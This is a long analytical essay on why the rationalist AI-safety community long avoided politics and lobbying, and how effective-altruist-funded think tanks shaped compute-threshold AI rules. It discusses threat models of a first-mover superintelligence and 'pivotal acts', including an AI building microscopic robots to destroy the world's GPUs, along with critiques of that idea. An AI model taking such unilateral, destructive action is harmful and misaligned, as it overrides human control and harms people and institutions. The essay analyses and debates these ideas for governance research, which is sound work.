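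Yu and Opfer found some evidence of this. In their own test, with 1,000 Americans recruited online, numeracy did not significantly widen the political gap. They then ran an unplanned analysis using each person's stated opinion on the topic instead of their politics. More numerate participants benefited more when the table agreed with their opinion. This was true of the skin cream too, which more than half of those asked about it had expected to make rashes worse. The finding needs a planned test. Oddly, across the whole sample, people read the gun table no better when it agreed with them (50% correct) than when it did not (52%).

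Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate the two causes in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). In three studies they measured people's factual beliefs about an issue and controlled for them. Political identity still had an effect. Reasoning skill did not strengthen that effect, but it fairly consistently strengthened the effect of prior beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues made a similar adjustment in their probability sample, and the political effect fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. They found no sign that numeracy strengthened the effect of prior beliefs.

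*Bayesian or biased?* compares people's judgements with correct reasoning more directly. In the first of its two studies, 501 people judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each judgement they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be accurate two times in three. The researchers could then calculate what each person ought to believe, using the same arithmetic as in the example of the Democrat and the Republican. People who did well on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct figure, and there was little evidence that they leaned further towards their own party than others did.

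In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler tested whether political bias remains when prior beliefs are controlled for. Participants answered a factual question with a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They were then told that the true answer was higher, or that it was lower, and judged whether to trust the message. Both messages were equally plausible by their own estimates, but participants put more trust in those that suited their politics, and their beliefs about the questions moved further apart. This is strong evidence that political motives distort judgement and that differences in prior belief cannot explain all the bias. The distortion was limited, because participants still responded to real information.

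### Whether avoiding political argument helps

In all these experiments, people answered questions alone. None of the researchers compared a group that avoids politics with one that discusses it, so this work doesn't test LessWrong's custom. Little and Nunnari come closest, because they separated party loyalty from the act of arguing.

Little and Nunnari's method relies on varying the order of information. Someone who reasons correctly should reach the same belief whatever order they learn the facts in. If people interpret the facts differently once they know which side they are on, the order will matter. Little and Nunnari used real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. In their first experiment, participants learned which party's members tended to back a proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it. The order made no difference.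 An endorsement from a participant's own party had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason, but that can be rational for someone who trusts the party's judgement.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition, without mentioning parties. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, intended support at the ballot was about 7% higher in the group told to defend the proposition than in the group told to attack it. Among participants who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

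This partly supports Yudkowsky's image of arguments as soldiers, since having a side to defend changed what people took from the same information. But the side didn't have to be a political party. A forum that discourages talk of elections but allows fierce debate about how soon superintelligence will arrive may therefore have failed to remove the main cause of the problem. It might do better to ask members to read the evidence before they take a position. Little and Nunnari also speculate that politicians and activists are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend their time arguing. If so, the risk of motivated reasoning is greater for someone who lobbies for an AI law than for someone who reads about it on LessWrong.

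Yudkowsky's narrower advice, to take examples from outside current politics, has somewhat better support. Kahan's most numerate participants did worse when the table was about guns than when it was about skin cream, and the Swedish participants read figures about a skincare product more accurately than figures about immigration. Yu and Opfer found no significant overall difference between their two topics. Still, the skin cream example works at least as well for teaching students to read such a table.

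When the subject has to be political, other methods can help people reason about it. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, had participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. Highly numerate people were then more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. Yu and Opfer drew the numbers as shaded lengths on a pair of lines, and accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, on political and neutral topics alike.

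Political opponents naturally offer competing interpretations, which a community misses if it never discusses politics. But LessWrong's moderators also worried that political threads would attract the wrong members and drive away good ones, and no experiment on individuals can settle that concern. A forum could test it by opening political threads to a random half of its members, then comparing how well the two halves reason and how many people leave each.

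## Why early AI risk work bypassed governments

Yudkowsky had reasons for not relying on governments before he wrote *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. He gave them in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He had a draft of the chapter by August 2006, about six months before the essay. The forum's norm against discussing politics did not exist yet, so the chapter's strategy can't have come from it, though the same distaste for politics may have influenced both the chapter and the essay.

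### How many people have to cooperate

The chapter classifies strategies for reducing risk according to how many people must cooperate. A *unanimous* strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a country's voters or legislature. A *local* strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to finish a particular task.

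Yudkowsky thought strategies that needed everyone's cooperation were impossible. He thought strategies that needed only a majority sometimes worked, but they took decades and looked easier than they were because history books focus on the movements that had an impact. He wrote that people should not start such a campaign unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to it, and that one life would not be enough. He thought raising $100 million would be hard, but vastly easier than changing policy across the world.

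The kind of strategy needed to make AI safe depends on how AI develops. If no single system can do catastrophic damage, and safe AIs can hold dangerous ones in check, then it is enough for most AIs to be safe, and laws could help. Yudkowsky suggested that legislators might require researchers to report publicly how they planned to keep their systems safe, or penalise those whose systems did harm.

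He expected something much faster. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. He imagined it using that time to develop molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, after which no human institution could react quickly enough to matter. The first AI to pass some threshold of ability would then decide the outcome for everyone, which he called a first-mover effect. Making most AIs safe would therefore offer no protection, but one success could be enough, because a safe AI that came first could deal with any later ones. Somebody had to build a safe AI on the first try, before anyone else built one to a lower standard, which was an extremely hard task but a local one.

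The chapter applies the same test to restraining technology. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one usually requires unanimity. MIRI now asks for a halt, even though its founder had called unanimous strategies impossible.

Yudkowsky did not claim to be certain that AI's abilities would jump suddenly. He thought that if they didn't, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy later, and the technical work would still be useful. But he also said such strategies take decades, so a movement that waited to see how AI developed would probably start its political work too late.

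### Early work on treaties and regulation

The Singularity Institute did consider a treaty. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) mentions a proposal by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, for global restrictions on dangerous technologies. The paper responds in one sentence that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI promises such large benefits and such an advantage over competitors. For this reason, it says, the institute's main approach has been to promote AI with reliably benevolent motives.

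The same paper recommends research into international cooperation, and into avoiding an arms race that might go to whoever gave up the most safety for speed. For this it cites "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", which Carl Shulman, one of its co-authors, had presented at a conference in Spain in July 2009. A few years later Kaj Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the proposals made so far in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. They covered regulating AI research and giving it up altogether, as well as ways of designing safer systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.)

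So people in and around MIRI were thinking about governments well before 2022. But these papers were written mainly for other researchers, and they are evidence of policy research, not lobbying.

### Pivotal acts

Under a local strategy, even if one team builds a safe AI, other teams can still build dangerous ones, so the first team has to use its AI to do something about them. Yudkowsky called a sufficiently decisive step a *pivotal act*. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia where he explained his ideas about alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. One example is using a limited AI to stop anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. Another is using it to copy researchers' minds into computers and run them 10,000 times faster, so they have time to finish the work on alignment. Rationalists often gave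 a more violent example, in which the AI builds microscopic robots that destroy the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

The definition is deliberately strict. The Arbital entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. Dealing the cards 1% more slowly is not pivotal, and raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Supporters of most AI laws could hope for roughly that kind of effect. The entry also rejects long chains of indirect benefit, such as the argument that research on truck driver unemployment will protect economic growth, keep countries on better terms and so make an arms race easier to prevent. People who work on policy often have to justify their work in roughly this way. Even a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies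 counts only as a borderline case.

Someone who accepted all this had little reason to lobby, because an ordinary law was too weak to count as a pivotal act, and a successful one would make the law unnecessary.

The term "pivotal act" can't explain much of the early neglect, because most rationalists learned it late. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post, reports that its author began hearing the term only in 2020, and more often after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. The underlying idea is older, since the first mover in the 2008 chapter plays the same role. A commenter on the post wanted to drop the term, arguing that it pushes people to invent heroic actions, which are mostly not how complex systems become safer.

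Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made a fuller case against the idea in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022). Dozens of people had argued to him that AGI could kill everyone, and that if the first team to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first team should use its AI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion followed. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. He also thought that merely planning such a "pivotal act" does harm, because rival companies that fear sabotage will hurry and take more risks. He wanted humanity to have an emergency means of disabling AI hardware,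 but he did not want AI companies to build it.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounded impossible in real life. He told Critch to try getting a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, because that should be vastly simpler. Another commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* suggested that technical and political ability are partial substitutes, so a group with less of one needs more of the other. By that reasoning, MIRI needed more political ability by the end of 2020, when its leaders concluded that their main research effort had largely failed.

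### Fear of starting an arms race

Some rationalists worried that governments would take AI too seriously. Critch's earlier essay *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot in our collective world-modeling* (2021) describes a time when influential members of the community deliberately avoided discussing whose values a powerful AI would serve, because they feared that states and businesses would start to worry about the answer and end up fighting over it. Critch sometimes kept quiet for the same reason. He quotes Yudkowsky, who recalled having to defend a fragile sense of common purpose whenever somebody asked "Friendly to who?" and who held Elon Musk, later a co-founder of OpenAI, partly responsible for destroying it. People with this fear would probably not have wanted to brief senators on the power of superintelligence.

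The best objection is that the silence had little effect. Critch pointed out that by 2021 the US and Chinese governments had already declared AI important, and restraint on LessWrong would not merge OpenAI with its rival DeepMind. Yudkowsky conceded that the common purpose might never have had any practical effect. Nobody knows whether the race would have started sooner if rationalists had talked more freely.

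Another worry was that a country that restrained itself would lose the race to one that did not. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an early LessWrong discussion, includes an anecdote from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had raised the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the US government would not block the creation of dangerous AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. Scott Alexander similarly argued that criticism from AI safety advocates would discourage careful companies and leave reckless ones ahead.

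Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, questioned whether this is a race at all. Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future of their field, compared three simple games. In each, two sides choose whether to build, and building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she calls a suicide race, if anyone builds, both sides lose ten units. In the third game, building brings that disaster with a probability of 50% and otherwise leads to the ordinary arms race. The payoffs to one side are:

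| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other side builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both sides build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, each side does better by building no matter what the other side does, while in the suicide race building is never the better choice. In the third game, each side does best by copying the other, so both can safely hold back if each expects the other to.

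The same arithmetic works for any probability of disaster, *p*. A side that builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p*, which beats doing nothing only when *p* is below 45%. If the other side is building anyway, joining in brings −1 − 10*p*, compared with −10 for holding back, so joining is better until *p* passes 90%. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up and that the loss from extinction is more than ten times the cost of building. If the loss is 1,000 units, building alone beats doing nothing only when *p* is below 1%, but the 90% threshold stays the same because a side that holds back dies in the disaster too. For anyone who puts the risk below 90%, a great deal therefore depends on whether diplomats can persuade the other side to stop.

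Grace also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the opponent puts everything into speed, an unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of any safety work also benefits the opponent. The best response in the model is to put everything into safety, though many people would expect it to be racing. Other plausible settings reverse the result. She concludes that nobody should assume there is a race without doing the calculations.

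### Fear of clumsy regulation

Nobody fully understands AI that does not yet exist, and legislators understand it less than most. Some rationalists therefore expected legislators to write the wrong rules and then stubbornly defend them. They also thought a frightened public might demand measures that did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

Grace replied that regulators do not need to understand a field to slow it down, and that ignorant ones do so every day without trying. Breaking a car takes much less knowledge than making it run well. This is a good answer for someone who wants all AI development to slow down. It is a weaker answer to Alexander's worry, because a badly aimed rule might slow only the most careful companies. It also does not help someone who wants a law to make a particular kind of system safe, since that does require understanding the field.

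Another reason was the fear of losing friends, since many AI safety researchers knew people at the AI companies and hoped to influence them. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, predicted that a push for regulation would fail because nearly everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also predicted that AI researchers would come to see the safety community as enemies and Luddites. Grace answered that AI researchers do not want to die either. The median respondent in surveys of the field gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction. Even if AI researchers saw a campaign by their friends as a betrayal, other people could run it.

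### Low trust in governments

Yudkowsky doubted that even capable governments could do much. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021, he argued that a few major governments working together could not save the world unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it, because somebody else would build AGI three months or two years later. In *AGI Ruin* the following June, he explained that others would catch up because powerful chips are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving. He expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too.

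Some LessWrong users had a lower opinion of politicians than this. One expected anything legislatures said about AI to matter about as much as the American record industry's attack on Napster, the music-sharing service. The record companies did win in court, and Napster shut down in 2001, but people went on sharing music by other means.

Grace objected that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and genetically modified food. She wrote that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year. Many countries restrict the genetic modification of humans though no treaty requires it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

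Most of Grace's examples are delays or national restrictions, and Yudkowsky never denied that governments could cause delay. He thought delay was nearly worthless because a single remaining developer would still kill everyone. Grace thought a couple of years could be very valuable, because researchers would have more time and because international relations and public opinion can change quickly, as opinion did when Covid spread in February 2020. They disagreed more about what anyone could do with the extra time than about how competent governments are.

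### Comparative advantage

One argument for research over policy was comparative advantage, the economic principle that people should do the work at which they are relatively best, even if other work is important. Early rationalists included many programmers and few lawyers or officials. Hardly anyone else was studying alignment, and when Yudkowsky wrote his chapter, he could find no major works on the catastrophic risks of AI to cite. Governments already employed plenty of people who knew how to write laws. The Singularity Institute was also tiny, and Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted in 2010 that it could not carry out all the research they recommended. After MIRI moved to policy, a dissenter within the organisation still maintained that research was its greater advantage in the long run.

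A group's advantages, though, depend partly on whom it recruits and what they practise. If a community works only on technical problems for 15 years, it will attract people who like technical problems, and its lack of political skill will come to seem inherent. Grace also objected that when people in AI safety asked what "we" should do, they usually meant themselves or the United States, and they dropped an idea if that group had no good options. But someone with no talent for lobbying can still talk to a person who has it.

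### The lack of an audience

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people who warned that AI could cause human extinction expected ridicule. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, compared worrying about such AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Rationalists who could not convince AI professors had little reason to think they could convince a congressional committee. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he had assumed stopping AI had no popular support, and that he might have been wrong.

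He and his colleagues had spent most of their outreach on technical people, so they had hardly tested the assumption. Grace suspected that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals in the same circles as the AI safety community. Before the pandemic she often explained the risk to Uber drivers, and she could not remember having trouble discussing it with a stranger. A make-up artist in a shop gave her a long speech about the dangers of advanced AI. Grace also cited a representative British survey in which only two of eight common stories about AI's future caused more excitement than concern.

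This is decent evidence that ordinary people would have listened. It is much weaker evidence that governments would have acted, because a driver can agree with a passenger without having to do anything about it, and Grace conceded that few people thought AI was the most pressing problem in the world. Still, a few meetings with legislators in, say, 2016 would have been an easy way to find out.

### Criticism from inside the community

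Critch's 2021 essay is the most direct attempt to connect the forum norm with a neglect of power. He counted 32 LessWrong posts that cited *Politics is the Mind-Killer* and had scores of at least 32. His theory was that people who doubt they can stay sane about politics avoid it, get no practice, and so become worse at it. The community then fills with people who dislike the subject. He labelled this part observation and speculation.

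He also gave an explanation unrelated to the norm. In graduate school, from around 2010 to 2013, he would tell other students that AI might kill everyone, and they would ask who got to decide how safe it should be, or whose values it would serve. These questions nearly always led the conversation away from extinction, and he became resistant to people who raised them. By 2015 he had come to think that conflicts between groups could contribute to extinction, and he met the same resistance in others. MIRI's research agenda may have reinforced this resistance by starting from the simplest case, one AI serving one person or group.

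Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Critch had conflated thinking about how conflict could lead to disaster, which was common in the community, with trying to shift power from one group to another, which the community avoided. He guessed that the first took up 10–20% of the community's work, against under 2% of the papers at a leading AI conference, and he thought rationalists and effective altruists were nearly as interested in governance as in alignment. Christiano himself deliberately avoided trying to shift power, preferring projects from which everyone gains. Critch accepted the comparison with AI researchers but argued that rationalists should instead compare themselves with the people who are best at gaining and using power, because those people will shape the future. He said the community mostly treated their skills with disdain. Neither man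 had measured anything beyond rough counts, but they agreed that the community was reluctant to take part in struggles over power, which lobbying often involves.

The question "Friendly to who?" also applied to the technical plan. The LessWrong critic of coherent extrapolated volition had noticed that designing an AI around humanity's values is itself political. A small team that built such an AI and used it for a pivotal act would be deciding on everyone's behalf whose values counted. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a later post by an OpenAI employee, describes AI safety efforts as "structurally power-seeking". The post points out that outsiders cannot easily tell a group that gathers power for good reasons from one that simply wants power, though it does not accuse anyone of selfishness.

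Grace looked for motives as well as arguments, and found several motives that people might be less willing to defend. Some hoped that a safe superintelligence would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Others found it painful to side with the Luddites, loved the intellectual problem of creating a mind, or disliked getting in the way of other people's projects. The phrase "slow down AI" made some think of sabotage and terrorism, so they stopped thinking about it before they considered more ordinary options, such as asking laboratories to agree on when to pause. Grace also noticed that people who met enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm treated political obstacles as a reason to give up. She wrote that if they had treated alignment the same way, Yudkowsky would have given up in 2005.

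Grace agreed with another writer that there had been something like a taboo on slowing AI down, and connected it with a fear of seeming uncooperative. Her list of reasons people gave for not trying to slow AI down does not include the custom of avoiding party politics. The list comes from conversations in her own part of the community, and people do not always recognise a habit as a reason, so the custom may still have had an influence. But the omission does suggest that the reasons rationalists gave were usually arguments about AI and the world, which others could have checked.

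## The institutions that set the first AI governance agenda

While MIRI concentrated on alignment, effective altruist donors funded research organisations that studied how governments might handle advanced AI. These organisations hired political scientists, lawyers and former intelligence officials. When ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject in Congress in 2023, they had five years of research and former colleagues inside the government. The first American rules on the strongest AI models drew heavily on their ideas. Those rules required developers to report on their models and share test results, but did not forbid anyone from training a stronger one.

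### GovAI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide audience. GovAI's first director was Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for the effective altruist careers podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that almost a dozen people at the institute had come together to work on governance.

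Five members of the GovAI team were full-time researchers by the end of 2018, according to Dafoe in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*. The Future of Humanity Institute had recently won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, and GovAI had $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. That year the team gave six talks at effective altruist conferences and spoke to officials, and Dafoe appeared at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence.

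*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set the field's research agenda. It asked readers to imagine that a leading AI company expects, with a big push, to reach superhuman ability in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months, and to consider what companies, governments and the public would need to have worked out beforehand. Dafoe saw four ways this could lead to catastrophe. AI surveillance could entrench dictators, or a sudden shift in military power could start a war between great powers. Developers could build superhuman systems that did not share human values, which was Yudkowsky's main fear. Competition could also force everyone to give up what they value to keep up. Dafoe thought a race would make developers much more likely to build systems that did not share human values, because safety work takes time that a racing company does not have.

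Dafoe divided the research into three parts. The first covers the technical facts, such as how fast AI is improving and what it needs. The second covers politics, meaning what companies, states and voters want and how they will compete for it. The third covers what institutions people would build if they managed to cooperate. He admitted that this part was the least developed.

The agenda included much stronger measures than any government has since adopted. Dafoe described four possible international bodies. The mildest, which he thought feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, would set safety standards. The next would also inspect for violations and authorise sanctions, and the third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would run AI development under a global monopoly, like the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed for nuclear technology in 1946. Dafoe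 also wrote that safety might require extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down.

AI governance researchers had from the beginning treated stopping dangerous projects as a question to study. Dafoe was cautious about the prospects for international cooperation. He listed six conditions that make it easier and thought AI compared badly with other fields on four of them. For example, inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, and a country that kept its promise might suffer badly if another cheated. But he also noted that China and the West were on better terms than most rivals in past arms races, a claim that was more reasonable in 2018 than it is now.

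### CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) began with far more money. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to launch CSET as a Washington think tank. The grant averaged $11 million a year, more than MIRI spent in any of those years.

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. He hired a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, and a Pentagon veteran who had worked on arms control. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate. Most of these people probably already knew how a federal department works.

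Open Philanthropy made the grant to CSET because it thought American security officials cared too much about staying technologically ahead. Superiority does not prevent accidents, and pursuing it single-mindedly could start an arms race. Open Philanthropy also thought that governments would have to act if AI kept advancing, and that they would act better with good advice. But it worried that regulation "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET could prompt it just by drawing attention to AI. Many rationalists had the same fear of clumsy regulation and took it as a reason to leave governments alone, whereas Open Philanthropy chose to fund careful advisers.

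It gave CSET another $46.9 million in 2021, bringing the total to about $102 million. Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, for instance, lists $3 million in 2022 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity.

### RAND and the fellowships

Matheny left CSET for the Biden White House in March 2021, and in 2022 became head of RAND, a large research organisation that has advised the US government on security since the 1940s. CSET's funders continued to support him there. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He put it into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers needed. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it funds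 most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

Open Philanthropy also paid to train people for government jobs. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of that year's group at $2,869,940. These people became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit that teaches policy to people with technical skills. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon then helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. Tax filings collected by the grants database Granted AI show that Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

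The table lists the larger grants that the funders have published.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55.0 million | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $0.45 million | Open Philanthropy |
| January and August 2021 | CSET | $46.9 million | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2022 | Technology Policy Fellowship | $2.9 million | Good Ventures |
| 2023 | GovAI | $3.0 million | Open Philanthropy |
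| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | RAND | $5.0 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024, three grants | GovAI | $3.5 million | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6.0 million | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2025, two grants | GovAI | $3.4 million | Open Philanthropy |
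| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |
| June 2025 | GovAI | $2.8 million | Good Ventures |

The gifts to RAND total $32 million, though Matheny spent part of this on RAND's graduate school and on research about China. GovAI received $2.5 million over two years to do research and train newcomers, according to Open Philanthropy.

By October 2023, several more AI think tanks had opened in Washington. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that most had links to effective altruism, and some wanted limits on developing advanced models.

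### From a grant to a rule

None of these organisations could make rules, so they influenced policy indirectly. A grant pays a researcher to develop a concept that officials can use, such as a way to define which AI models deserve scrutiny. Some researchers then take government jobs, and others brief the people who hold them. When officials have to draft a rule quickly, they use concepts they already know, including some that their own staff may have helped develop.

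The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 makes the move into government easier by letting universities and nonprofits lend it their staff. Documents obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny used the law to bring Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Buchanan worked on AI policy and helped design the restrictions on selling the best AI chips to China.

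Others had similar careers. Remco Zwetsloot wrote a reading list on AI and international security for GovAI in 2018 and later co-founded Horizon. Jeff Alstott worked in the White House at the same time as Matheny and then joined him at RAND.

The organisations also supplied Congress with witnesses. The heads of RAND and CSET both testified at a House hearing in June 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Three months later, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on threats from advanced technology. *Senate Hearing 118-136* (U.S. Senate, 2023) lists three witnesses, including one from RAND and one from CSET. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". No comparable witness from MIRI appeared at either hearing.

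### The training-compute threshold

The best-documented example of an idea that went through all these steps is the training-compute threshold, which limits a rule to models trained with more than a set number of operations.

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe already treated computing power as something researchers should measure and states might want to control. Open Philanthropy later gave GovAI $50,532 for a workshop on compute strategy. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than 20 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published a proposal for regulating "frontier AI". They needed a definition that regulators could apply before anyone knew what a model could do, and suggested training compute as one option, with 10^26 FLOP as an example. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats such a threshold as an initial filter for identifying the few models that regulators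 should examine properly.

RAND took the idea to Washington. In April 2023 Alstott sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to a network of policy groups, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. That September he gave the Senate subcommittee a more developed proposal, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), which recommended six actions, three of them on large-scale computing. Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips would report them to the government and check who was using them for very large computations. Developers would guard against the theft of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times the largest training run until then. An independent assessor would examine those models before, during and after training, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches,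 and could hold back any that were not safe enough.

Matheny told RAND staff in October that their analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

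In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, cited reporting by Politico that RAND had given the White House substantial written drafts for the order, especially for the section on safety. RAND's spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order did cover all six subjects, but it only asked for reports, whereas Alstott wanted someone to be able to hold back an unsafe model. That power was the part of his plan that came closest to stopping frontier training.

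RAND clearly helped with the drafting. It is harder to say whether the White House would have chosen a compute threshold without RAND, because GovAI and its co-authors had already published the idea and people at the leading companies had endorsed it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but other lawmakers had taken up the threshold by then.

| Proposal or rule | Threshold (operations) | What developers above it must do |
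|---|---|---|
| Alstott's testimony, September 2023 | 10^26 | Secure the model and submit to an independent assessor who could hold it back |
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Report training, security and test results to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it and report serious incidents |
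| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Report serious incidents and, if the company is large, publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Similar duties to California's |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so its developer would have duties under the European law but not under California's. European law presumes that a model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", but the developer can try to rebut this. California also counts the computation a developer uses to modify a model after its first training, and it reserves the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

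The researchers' connection to the European number is harder to trace than their connection to the American one. The state laws' number is easier to trace because both laws repeat the figure from the executive order.

Researchers kept working on the threshold's weaknesses after it became law, the kind of detailed repair that a well-staffed research field does well. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), another Washington think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, projected the future cost and size of training runs and examined what they would mean for a regulatory threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) looks for ways a company could build a powerful model while staying below the legal limit, and proposes changes to close those loopholes.

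### What the agenda favoured and what it left out

The policy options that came out of this network were similar, and a company could follow all of them while continuing to train larger models. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, share the results, and report large training runs. They would also write safety frameworks, which say what a company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The government would limit the sale of advanced chips to China.

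In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Open Philanthropy, the main funder, reported more than 320 grants worth over $450 million, including grants for technical research, and invited governance proposals in six areas: technical governance, policy development, frontier company policies, international governance, law, and the analysis of strategy and threats. Research on a halt to AI development could have fit several of these areas, but none covered persuading voters or legislators to support one.

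There were respectable reasons for this. In 2019 the funder had thought even ordinary regulation might come too early. Officials were more likely to listen to advice they could act on, and a reporting requirement could withstand objections from a company's lawyers. As Dafoe had said, how to verify an international halt was an unsolved problem, so research on measuring computing power was useful whatever its eventual purpose. MIRI's current proposal for a halt also relies on compute thresholds.

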